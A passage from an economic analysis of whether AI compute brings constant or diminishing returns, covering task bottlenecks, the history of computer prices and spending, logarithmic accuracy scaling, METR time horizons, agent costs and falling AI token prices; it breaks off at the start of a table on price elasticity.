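A low σ matters less once AI can do all the research work and the lab can buy more chips, because both the researchers and the experiments then run on compute. The replication argument applies in that case, and research effort can keep pace with compute even if neither input can replace the other. Until AI can do all the work, human researchers are a bottleneck that buying chips does not remove.

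### When the bottleneck moves

The low ceilings above apply when the set of tasks AI can do is fixed. As AI improves, it takes over some of the tasks that were holding output back, and people can concentrate on the rest. Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. People are equally good at every task and move freely to the ones AI can't do. Compute is measured by how many human workforces it could replace, and output is 1 when people do everything.

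| Compute | Output if AI can do 50% of tasks throughout | Share of tasks AI can do if it keeps improving | Output if AI keeps improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 90% | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 99% | 101 |

If the set of tasks AI can do stays fixed, the second tenfold increase in compute raises output by only about 9%. If AI keeps improving and takes on more tasks, the same increase raises output ninefold, which is close to constant returns. But this requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink about as fast as compute grows, from 50% to 10% and then to 1%.

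*GATE*'s automation rule doesn't meet this condition for most of the transition. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks at the start, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds another tenth of all tasks. Even with unlimited running compute, the economy in the table would start with a ceiling of 4. The first four tenfold increases would raise the ceiling to 6.3, 11, 25 and 100, and the fifth would remove it. Returns to compute could therefore be well below constant for several orders of magnitude of compute growth, even though the economy ends up with constant returns.

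*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this process in AI research. In the model, better technology lets each unit of compute do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Each effect has its own elasticity, so a forecaster can't infer how fast that share shrinks just from how efficiently AI uses compute. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether those would stop progress first.

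Jones and Tonetti accept that automation moves the bottleneck, and they explain most past growth this way. In their model, output becomes proportional to capital once machines can do everything, which is consistent with Restrepo's result that AI eventually takes over every bottleneck. They disagree with the optimists mostly about how long this takes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that the large gains will not come until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

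Data on GDP growth will not settle the disagreement soon. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, GDP looks the same for 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or people always keep 3% of them.

Compute's share of income could show earlier whether AI is still taking over tasks. In the example above, the share falls from 50% to 1% if AI remains limited to half of the tasks, because compute becomes abundant while people remain scarce. The share rises to 99% if AI keeps taking over tasks. Wages almost quadruple in the first case, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, but hardly change in the second. In real data, chipmakers' profits and slow adoption would make changes in both compute's share and wages harder to interpret.

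Studies of individual tasks would give more direct evidence. Benjamin Jones suggests breaking research projects into small tasks and recording which ones AI can do reliably and more cheaply than people. PaperBench, a test in which AI tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, already divides the work into 8,316 gradable tasks, and the best system could do 21% of them when he wrote. Repeating such measurements would show how fast the human share shrinks as compute grows. To estimate σ, he proposes experiments that vary how much of each input a project gets. An AI lab could give some research teams more compute and others more AI assistance, then compare how much faster each group progressed.

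## What happened to the value of a computation as computers spread?

Ordinary computing is the closest precedent for a rapid expansion in AI compute. For more than half a century, engineers made computation cheaper at a rate with few parallels in economic history. People bought far more of it, but their spending grew much more slowly than the amount they bought.

### The falling cost of a computation

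*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates the cost of computation from the days of pencil and paper to 2006. Nordhaus collected prices and performance for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers. His unit of computing power is the speed of one person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He compared early machines by their speed of addition, later ones by formulas that also counted multiplication and memory, and still later ones by benchmarks with tasks such as playing chess and recognizing faces.

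Linking such different measures could have introduced errors, so he checked the result directly. A colleague had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By that test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times in the linked series.

Nordhaus counted running costs as well as the price of the machine, which he spread over time using an interest rate of 10% and depreciation of 10% a year. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation, and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages.

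Almost all of the fall in the cost of computation came after 1945. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk using its adding machine could do in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. Electronic computers then made computation rapidly cheaper for six decades.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) continued the series to 2022 with benchmark scores and release prices for individual chips. It covers both ordinary processors and graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers later adopted for AI.

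| What the estimate covers | Period | Average fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machines (Nordhaus) | 1945–1955 | 36% |
| | 1955–1965 | 35% |
| | 1965–1975 | 30% |
| | 1975–1985 | 19% |
| | 1985–1995 | 52% |
| | 1995–2006 | 46% |
| Ordinary processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2000–2005 | 36% |
| | 2005–2015 | 19% |
| | 2015–2022 | 3% |
| GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2006–2015 | 28% |
| | 2015–2022 | 17% |

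Around 2004, chipmakers could no longer fit more transistors on a chip without using more power. Clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers added more cores to each chip instead, which helps only with work that can run in parallel. GPUs suit that kind of work, so their costs kept falling faster. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computation moved to GPUs, so their estimates of the overall decline in cost after 2015 range from 4% to 17% a year, depending on their assumptions.

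### What businesses spent on computers

US businesses spent $192 million on computers in 1960 and $103 billion in 2000, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series. This spending rose from about 0.04% of GDP to 1.0%, based on GDP figures from the Federal Reserve's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*. These figures leave out computers bought by households and governments.

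The share rose unevenly. It reached 0.78% in 1984, fell to 0.61% by 1991, and rose again through the 1990s. It then fell for most of the period from 2000 to 2016, ending at 0.53%. Businesses spent slightly less on computers in 2016 than in 2000, even before adjusting for inflation.

Epoch AI suggests that markets for computing products had become saturated. A first mobile phone is very useful, but a second adds little because a person can use only one at a time. New products can restart spending growth, but unless they arrive very quickly or are unusually valuable, computing stays a small part of the economy.

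Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, explains that economists watch this share because a rise as computing gets cheaper is a sign that information can easily replace other goods and inputs. Growth could not speed up dramatically without such replacement. His tests on US data suggested that no such speedup was near.

AI has since reversed the decline. Business investment in computers reached $271 billion in 2025, or 0.88% of GDP. In the second quarter of 2026 it reached an annual rate of $406 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. That is about 1.3% of 2025 GDP and well above the 2000 peak. But companies buy computers based on what they expect to earn, so the surge is better evidence of their expectations than of what users will pay for AI.

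### A rough returns exponent

Spending on computing can be compared with estimates of how much computing people had. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated that the computing capacity of the world's general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year between 1986 and 2007, or about 15,000-fold in total. A later version, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012), put the rate at 61%.

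Over the same 21 years, US business spending on computers rose only 2.9-fold, or about 5% a year. With spending as the measure of output, the returns exponent is the ratio of the two growth rates, which have to be logarithmic when growth is this fast:

exponent = ln(2.9) / ln(15,000) ≈ 0.11

At that exponent, each doubling of computing capacity came with a rise of about 8% in spending.

This estimate compares American spending with worldwide capacity, and world spending probably grew faster than American spending. If world spending grew by 10% a year, the exponent would be about 0.2. Hilbert and López also measured what computers could do if they ran all the time, but many sat idle.

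US data alone can provide a second estimate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* tracks quality-adjusted computer prices. Dividing business spending on computers by this index gives the quality-adjusted quantity of computers that businesses bought each year.

| Period | Growth in spending per year | Growth in quantity per year | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
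| 1960–1980 | 23% | 53% | 0.49 |
| 1980–2000 | 11% | 31% | 0.39 |
| 2000–2016 | −0.2% | 7% | about 0 |
| 2016–2025 | 12% | 11% | 1.04 |

For 1986 to 2007, this method gives an exponent of about 0.25, more than double the first estimate. The official index shows computer prices falling much more slowly than Nordhaus's series does, so it implies that businesses bought less additional computing. Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap. First, official statisticians based their index on the prices of components rather than on how fast a machine does a given task. Second, the price of a computer covers more than the processor, and the rest did not get cheaper as quickly. In late 2005, the processor in one $809 Dell computer cost $218, and the remainder of the price covered disks, ports, software, assembly and so on.

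The apparent constant returns in the last row mostly reflect the price index, which barely moved between 2016 and 2025. If the price of a unit doesn't change, spending and quantity must grow at the same rate. If prices had instead fallen by 17% a year, as Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs up to 2022, the same spending would have bought much more computing, and the exponent would be about 0.37.

Before the AI boom, the exponent was probably between 0 and 0.5. Even that range may overstate the returns to computing, because economic growth and better software also raised spending. Business spending on computers fell from 0.73% to 0.66% of GDP between 1986 and 2007, so economic growth alone could explain the entire increase in dollars. With the economy and software held fixed, the exponent could have been close to zero.

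### The last computation and all the others

If a computer maker charges far more than its costs, a rival can undercut it, so competition passes most of a fall in costs on to buyers. Buyers then add new uses until they run out of ones worth more than the price. The value of an additional computation therefore falls along with its price. Nordhaus likewise thinks that as the cost of computing fell over time, its marginal productivity probably fell by a similar amount.

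This applies only to the last computation, and the earlier ones can be worth as much as before. A firm might want to run 100 calculations worth $10 each, 10,000 worth 10 cents each, and a million worth a tenth of a cent each.

| Price per calculation | Calculations bought | Spending | Total value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 5 cents | 10,100 | $505 | $2,000 |
| 0.05 cents | 1,010,100 | $505 | $3,000 |

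The firm gets about 10,000 times as many calculations for almost the same money. Their total value triples, and nearly all of the increase goes to the firm rather than to the computer's seller. Consumer surplus, or just surplus when the buyer is a firm, is the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it.

An exponent based on spending therefore understates how much buyers gained. In the example, that exponent is almost zero, while one based on total value is about 0.12. A computer maker can't use the surplus to finance its next factory, but the surplus matters when judging whether computers made people better off. Total value in the example still grows far more slowly than the number of calculations, because the firm did the most valuable ones first.

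Much of the world's added capacity went to uses that nobody would have paid for at 1960s prices. In 1986, general-purpose computers accounted for 41% of the computing capacity that Hilbert and López measured. By 2007 their share had fallen to 3%, and most of the rest was in graphics chips, which drew images on screens.

Nordhaus's benchmarks could include only tasks that the machines of the time could handle, so they miss the gains that came from entirely new uses of computers. For example, nobody in 1966 could have bought a simulation of quantum physics at any reasonable price. A price index based on what people do with computers today would have fallen even faster.

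### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as the productivity paradox. By then computation had been getting cheaper at double-digit rates for four decades, with little visible effect on economy-wide productivity.

Nordhaus argues that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. Progress in one kind of capital helps the economy roughly in proportion to that capital's share of the total. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. The same rate of improvement would therefore have contributed more than 20 times as much in 2000 as in 1945.

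Growth accounting similarly splits economic growth into contributions from each input, calculated roughly as the input's share of income multiplied by its growth rate. If we use spending on new computers as a stand-in for the income that computers earned, the official data imply that computers added about 0.14 percentage points a year to US growth between 1985 and 1995, and about 0.3 points a year between 1995 and 2000. The contribution rose because businesses were spending a larger share of GDP on computers and the quantity they bought was growing faster. These figures leave out software and the rising productivity of computer makers.

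More careful studies also found that the gains arrived in the 1990s. Coyle and Hampton cite a 2013 literature review by Biagi, which concluded that information technology played a major role in speeding up US productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. Companies that made the technology became more productive, and companies that used it invested heavily in it. Europe generally benefited less than the US.

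Computers contributed noticeably to growth because their quantity was rising by almost 40% a year. Even at the peak in 2000, when computer spending was about 1% of GDP, a 1% increase in the quantity of computers would have raised output by only about 0.01% by this method. The late arrival of these gains therefore doesn't mean that returns to computing were rising.

Productivity growth then slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s. Coyle and Hampton doubt that computing caused the slowdown, since its cost continued to fall quickly for another decade. They argue that digital technology, including more computing power, does little for companies that don't also invest in skills and reorganize their work, and that only a minority have done both.

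### Whether AI will follow the same path

A spreadsheet needs someone to fill it in and act on the result, so the number of people at desks and the hours they had limited how much ordinary computing was worth buying. AI that can do a whole job doesn't need such a user. In early 2025, Epoch AI noted that labor earns about 60% of US income, while spending on computing hardware was about 0.6% of GDP. It argues that if AI replaced workers across the economy, spending on compute could rise 100-fold as a share of GDP.

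That would be a much larger market than computers ever had, but it would not necessarily mean constant returns. If the stock of compute grew 10,000-fold while spending on it grew 100-fold, the exponent would be 0.5, about the same as for computers between 1960 and 1980. If the economy also grew tenfold, spending would grow 1,000-fold and the exponent would be 0.75. The exponent would reach 1 only if the economy grew 100-fold.

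Computers also replaced people in their earliest use, when adding machines took over from clerks who added up columns of figures. A human wage set the value of a calculation only while machines that could do it were scarce, and at first each machine was worth several clerks' time. Nordhaus estimates that in 2005 the United States had about a trillion times as much computing power as its workforce could have supplied by hand. Businesses spent 0.65% of GDP on computers that year. At clerks' wages, the same computing would have cost about a trillion times the country's wage bill.

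The same could happen to a legal memo or a computer program. When few AI systems can write one, its price may stay close to what a person would charge. Once compute is plentiful, competition would push the price toward the cost of running the model, and buyers would use the extra supply for less valuable things. AI prices are already falling in this way. Epoch AI accepts that the added uses could also become less valuable if AI stalled at roughly the level of chatbots, because further compute would bring sharply diminishing returns once nearly everyone had a good chatbot for routine tasks.

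The best reason to expect a different outcome with AI is that a clerk's calculating machine could only calculate. When sums became cheap, companies could not switch the machine to work that was still expensive. If AI could do any job, companies could shift compute toward whatever work remained scarce, as in Restrepo's model, and the marginal value of compute would fall less.

Computers also took on new uses between 1960 and 2007, including payrolls, word processing, design, email and online shopping, and the exponents above already include the spending those uses attracted. For returns to AI compute to stay constant, AI's new uses would have to be worth considerably more, relative to the growth in compute, than all the uses people found for computers in those decades.

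## Does spending more compute on one task bring proportionally more?

Besides finding new uses for additional compute, people can put more of it into each task, by training a better model or letting a model work longer before it answers. This improves the results, but each further improvement usually takes several times as much compute as the last.

### Why accuracy follows the logarithm of compute

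On many tests, accuracy rises by about the same number of percentage points each time compute grows tenfold:

accuracy = a + g × log₁₀(compute)

Here a is a constant and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If g is 10 percentage points, going from 50% to 60% takes ten times the compute, and going from 50% to 70% takes a hundred times. At 50% accuracy the returns exponent is about 0.09, so 1% more compute raises the number of correct answers by less than 0.1%.

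This pattern arises because tests mix tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose a model attempts every task many times and a reliable check picks out any correct attempt. For a quarter of the tasks, each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success. For the other three quarters, the chances are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 respectively.

| Attempts per task | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
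| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

After the first row or two, each tenfold increase adds about 25 points because it makes another quarter of the tasks solvable. But the success rate on any single task stays near zero for a while, then climbs to 100% and stays there.

Longer reasoning works similarly. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, from The Decoder, reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task scales with the time a human expert would take. If a test has as many tasks that take experts one to ten hours as tasks that take them six minutes to an hour, each tenfold increase in tokens should let the model solve about the same number of additional tasks. In training, a model's avoidable error in predicting text falls by a roughly constant percentage with each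 tenfold increase in compute, so equal improvements again require ever larger increases in compute.

### A curve from cybersecurity tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 could break into two simulated networks. The larger attack had 32 steps. Progress rose with the logarithm of the tokens used, and a tenfold increase from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no observed plateau.

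A 59% gain from ten times the compute corresponds to a returns exponent of 0.2 and an 84% drop in average progress per token. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of the larger attack with 10 million tokens, or about a million tokens per step. If it achieved the full 59% gain, it would complete about 5.8 more steps with the next 90 million tokens, at about 16 million tokens each. If the next tenfold increase in tokens added the same number of steps, those 5.8 steps would take another 900 million tokens, or about 155 million each.

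AISI found that many earlier models plateaued quickly on large compute budgets because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, recent models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines six models on tests of software engineering, mathematics and medicine as well. It warns that tests with small budgets can miss abilities that appear only at larger ones. More compute therefore helps better models over a wider range, though each gain within that range still takes more compute than the last.

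### Training compute and the length of tasks

Researchers can measure progress by task length as well as accuracy. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long human experts take to do over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in much less than two hours.

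METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Each equal gain on that logarithmic scale multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Logarithmic growth in accuracy and exponential growth in task length can therefore describe the same progress.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across all the models, ten times the compute went with tasks about five times as long. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the factor was 3.2, based on only four models. Both factors overstate the effect of compute alone, because later models also had better algorithms. Release dates predicted task length better than compute did.

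Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to separate the effects of training compute and better algorithms on time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves as developers use more compute for experiments. OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. The model implies that if compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves.

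One estimate is that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, close to the rate at which compute grew. Compute alone would then account for only about half of the growth, measured in logarithms, in the length of tasks that models can complete. This implies a returns exponent near 0.5, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms would let models complete tasks about three times as long.

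As a check, they compared different sizes of the same model in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms hardly varied. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, over about four orders of magnitude, but flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. The fit improved when they adjusted for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and training data. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

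One forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028, puts a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast leaves out the possibility that AI researchers speed up the work without more compute. It also starts from a horizon that doubles every seven months, and growth has since accelerated. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending.

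Measurements have become less precise at long time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The growth trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

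Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Estimates of the return to compute that rely on models' progress through the easier range may be too high for longer tasks.

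### Do agents cost more per hour of work?

Completing longer tasks would be less useful if the compute needed grew faster than the length of the tasks. In a series of essays from 2025 and 2026, Toby Ord argues that recent AI progress has required exponentially growing inputs. Part of his argument, as gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarizes it, is that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users, but the longer thinking has to be paid for each time the model is used.

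Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, examined a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. For example, a model that needs $20 to complete tasks that take a person two hours would cost $10 an hour. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour on the same chart, whatever the length of the task.

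On each model's curve, he marked the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the tasks the model can complete by only 1%. The lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near their limits, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. The longer tasks therefore cost about 25 times as much, though they were less than three times as long.

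Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest and at saturation. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend shows when AI can first do a task, but companies will have to wait longer before paying AI to do it is worthwhile.

Ord acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that he did not fit a trend or plot costs against release dates. The models with the highest hourly costs are OpenAI models whose prices METR estimated from the price of o1, an older and expensive model.

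A more basic problem with his method is that the spending on the chart is a limit that applies to every task, including tasks much longer than the model's horizon. Solving some of those longer tasks raises the horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to cover their cost. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore assigns the cost of a very long task to a shorter one.

METR's public data on individual runs show much lower costs. The median cost was $1.29 when GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours. Successful runs near the 50% horizon have cost a small fraction of human pay, recently about 3%, and that fraction has not trended upward across successive frontier models. Including failed runs, which may cost more, produces no upward trend either. Horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, even counting only runs that cost less than 1/32 of human pay. These data are better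 evidence of what tasks cost than Ord's chart, and they suggest that rising spending per hour of work does not drive METR's trend. Ord's curves still show that pushing a given model toward its limit brings steeply diminishing returns.

Retrying failed tasks can also become expensive. *Agent economics* builds on Ord's idea that an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, the agent succeeds a quarter of the time on a task two half-lives long and an eighth of the time on a task three half-lives long. The expected number of attempts doubles with each half-life, while a person's cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. If one attempt costs 3% of a person's pay for the same task, the agent is cheaper up to about five half-lives. Making attempts ten times cheaper raises that limit only to about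 eight half-lives, whereas doubling the half-life doubles the length of task worth giving the agent.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that someone can tell which attempts succeeded. METR's results for GPT-5 cast doubt on the first assumption. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying would help mainly with the remaining third.

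### What better algorithms offset

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a fixed result. In AISI's tests, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. If GPT-4o had completed 59% more steps with every tenfold increase in tokens, it would have needed about 6,000 times as many tokens to get as far. This comparison overstates the savings if the newer model uses more compute per token. Comparing training compute avoids that problem. The open model Qwen2 72B was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks.

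Costs have fallen at a similar pace. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a gain that requires ten times the budget today would fit within the current budget in about 11 months. Even if o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit, the cost of the same performance would fall below the human rate of $120 an hour in about five months. High costs would then delay the use of AI agents, not prevent it.

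This offset shifts the curve but doesn't change its logarithmic shape. A company that wants the next gain immediately still has to multiply its compute, and if algorithms stopped improving, it would have to do so for every later gain too.

### When a small gain in accuracy is worth a lot

A 5-point gain in accuracy can be worth far more than 5% if the work has no value until all of it is done. A bank that moves its records to a new system, for example, gets little from a transfer that fails at the last step. Suppose a project succeeds only if every step does, and each tenfold increase in compute raises the success rate of a single step by 5 points. If the project has many steps, each tenfold increase can raise its chance of success by far more than 5%.

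| Compute | Success rate of one step | Finished projects of 20 steps | Finished projects of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.2% | 0.0014% |
| 10 | 85% | 3.9% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% | 7.7% |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly triples the number of 20-step projects finished. Returns still diminish, with an exponent near 0.5, but far less than for single steps. The same increase multiplies the number of 50-step projects finished by 15 to 20, so output grows faster than compute even though the accuracy of each step rises only with the logarithm of compute. These increasing returns last only until steps almost never fail. Agents that can notice and repair their own mistakes depend less on getting every step right, so they would gain less from each improvement in step accuracy.

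A success can also be worth much more than the compute used to achieve it. The tasks that GPT-5 completed for a median of $1.29 would have taken an engineer one to two hours, at $120 an hour. At these prices, a buyer could spend ten times as much on compute for a modest rise in the success rate and still gain more than the added cost.

### Tasks that gain nothing from more compute

Routine work offers much less room for improvement. If a cheap model already sorts 98% of a company's emails correctly, unlimited compute can fix only the other 2%. Sorting an email might save 10 cents of someone's time, so a perfect model would be worth at most a fifth of a cent more per email.

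The exception is routine work where mistakes are expensive. If missing a clause in a contract costs $100,000, raising the detection rate from 98% to 99% is worth $1,000 for each contract that contains such a clause.

Much real work is still far from this limit, because benchmark tasks are cleaner than most jobs. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability with data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. More compute may therefore still help with many tasks that look easy on a benchmark, if it helps models cope with missing context and unclear goals.

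### How much compute a task is worth

The logarithmic formula also determines how much a buyer should spend on a task. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the chance of success, and a success is worth V dollars. When the buyer has already spent S dollars, one more dollar adds about 0.043 × V / S in expected value. It is worth spending until that equals a dollar, which happens when:

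S = 0.043 × V

The buyer should therefore spend about 4.3% of what a success is worth, which is $430 on a $10,000 project and 43 cents on a $10 errand. Using ten times as much compute on the errand would cost another $3.87 and add $1 of expected value.

The price of compute does not appear in the formula, so if the price halves, the buyer uses twice as much compute on each task and pays the same. As long as accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, cheaper compute does not raise the revenue from existing tasks. More revenue has to come from additional tasks, more valuable tasks, or models that gain more accuracy from each tenfold increase in compute.

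## How much more AI do buyers use when its price falls?

A buyer who follows the spending rule above has a price elasticity of demand of 1, meaning that a 1% lower price raises the quantity they buy by about 1% and leaves their spending unchanged. Across the whole market, the elasticity could be higher, because cheaper AI may attract new users and new tasks, or lower, if most buyers already have nearly all the AI they want. The elasticity determines how much more AI companies earn when they sell more of the same AI.

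### How far prices have fallen

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. Over two years, the price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell by a factor of about 1,000, or roughly 97% a year. In the 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis also report a roughly thousandfold fall in the price of intelligence.

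The rate depends heavily on the task. Using six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the rate was 40-fold. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, so they may not continue. These examples come from the same data, with prices per million tokens:

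| Performance level | Original price | Cheapest later model at that level | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on general knowledge | $60 (November 2021) | $0.07 (October 2024) | 860-fold |
| GPT-4 on general knowledge | $37.50 (March 2023) | $0.18 (February 2025) | 210-fold |
| GPT-4 on PhD-level science | $37.50 (March 2023) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 310-fold |
| GPT-4o on PhD-level science | $7.50 (May 2024) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 63-fold |

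Because newer models write longer answers, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of running whole benchmarks. It still finds rapid declines, but notes that much recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. It also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and 3.2-fold a year on another.

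Prices fall much more slowly if performance isn't held fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated how long prices take to halve in three price tiers. Prices halved in 1.1 years for models under $0.50 per million input tokens (a fall of about 47% a year) and in 1.55 years for models between $0.50 and $5. Above $5 there was no clear trend, partly because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often launched at high prices. Du's method also misses some of the decline in the top tier, because a model leaves that tier once its price drops below $5.

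Prices still differ widely between similar products. In late 2026, the software developer Simon Willison reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each cost $0.10 per million input tokens. Google's cheapest Gemini 4 model cost 15 times as much, and on December 1 Google was scheduled to double the prices of two Gemini 4 models that were more capable.

### Lower costs and saturation

A falling token price can mean that compute has become more productive or that its owners are running out of valuable uses. Suppose a company's chip produces a million tokens an hour, which sell for $2. If better software doubles the chip's output and the price falls to $1 per million, the chip still earns $2 an hour. But if the company had instead doubled its output by buying a second chip, and had to cut the price to $1 to find buyers, each chip would earn only $1 an hour, which would be a sign of saturation.

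Much of the actual price decline came from lower costs. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes the journal version of Demirer's study on three causes: models that need less computation for the same performance, better hardware and serving software, and competition. Du attributes almost the entire decline to software and model design. But that figure is whatever remains after subtracting the measured inputs, so it also includes any reduction in profit margins.

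Margins seem to have shrunk. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million tokens, OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du argues that nobody could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning inherently cost $15 to provide. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that prices of openly licensed models, which many companies can host, fell much less than prices overall. The paper suggests that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of proprietary ones.

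OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 probably reflected both lower costs and a thinner margin. The company sold GPT-5.6 in three versions, from the most powerful, Sol, through Terra to the cheapest, Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that three weeks after launch, OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80% and Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that one set of software improvements cut the cost of serving the model by 20% and that another made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would justify a price cut of about 30%. Other savings or a thinner margin must account for the rest of Luna's cut, and Axios notes that cheap Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI.

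### From elasticity to revenue

If the price elasticity e is constant, the quantity that buyers want is

quantity = k × price^(−e)

where k reflects everything else that affects demand, such as the number of users and the quality of the models. Revenue is price times quantity, so for a given k:

revenue ∝ quantity^(1 − 1/e)

If a company runs the same models on more compute, the quantity it sells grows in proportion to compute. The returns exponent for revenue is then 1 − 1/e, where e is the price elasticity of demand.

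| Price elasticity | Returns exponent for revenue | Price after output grows tenfold | Revenue after output grows tenfold |
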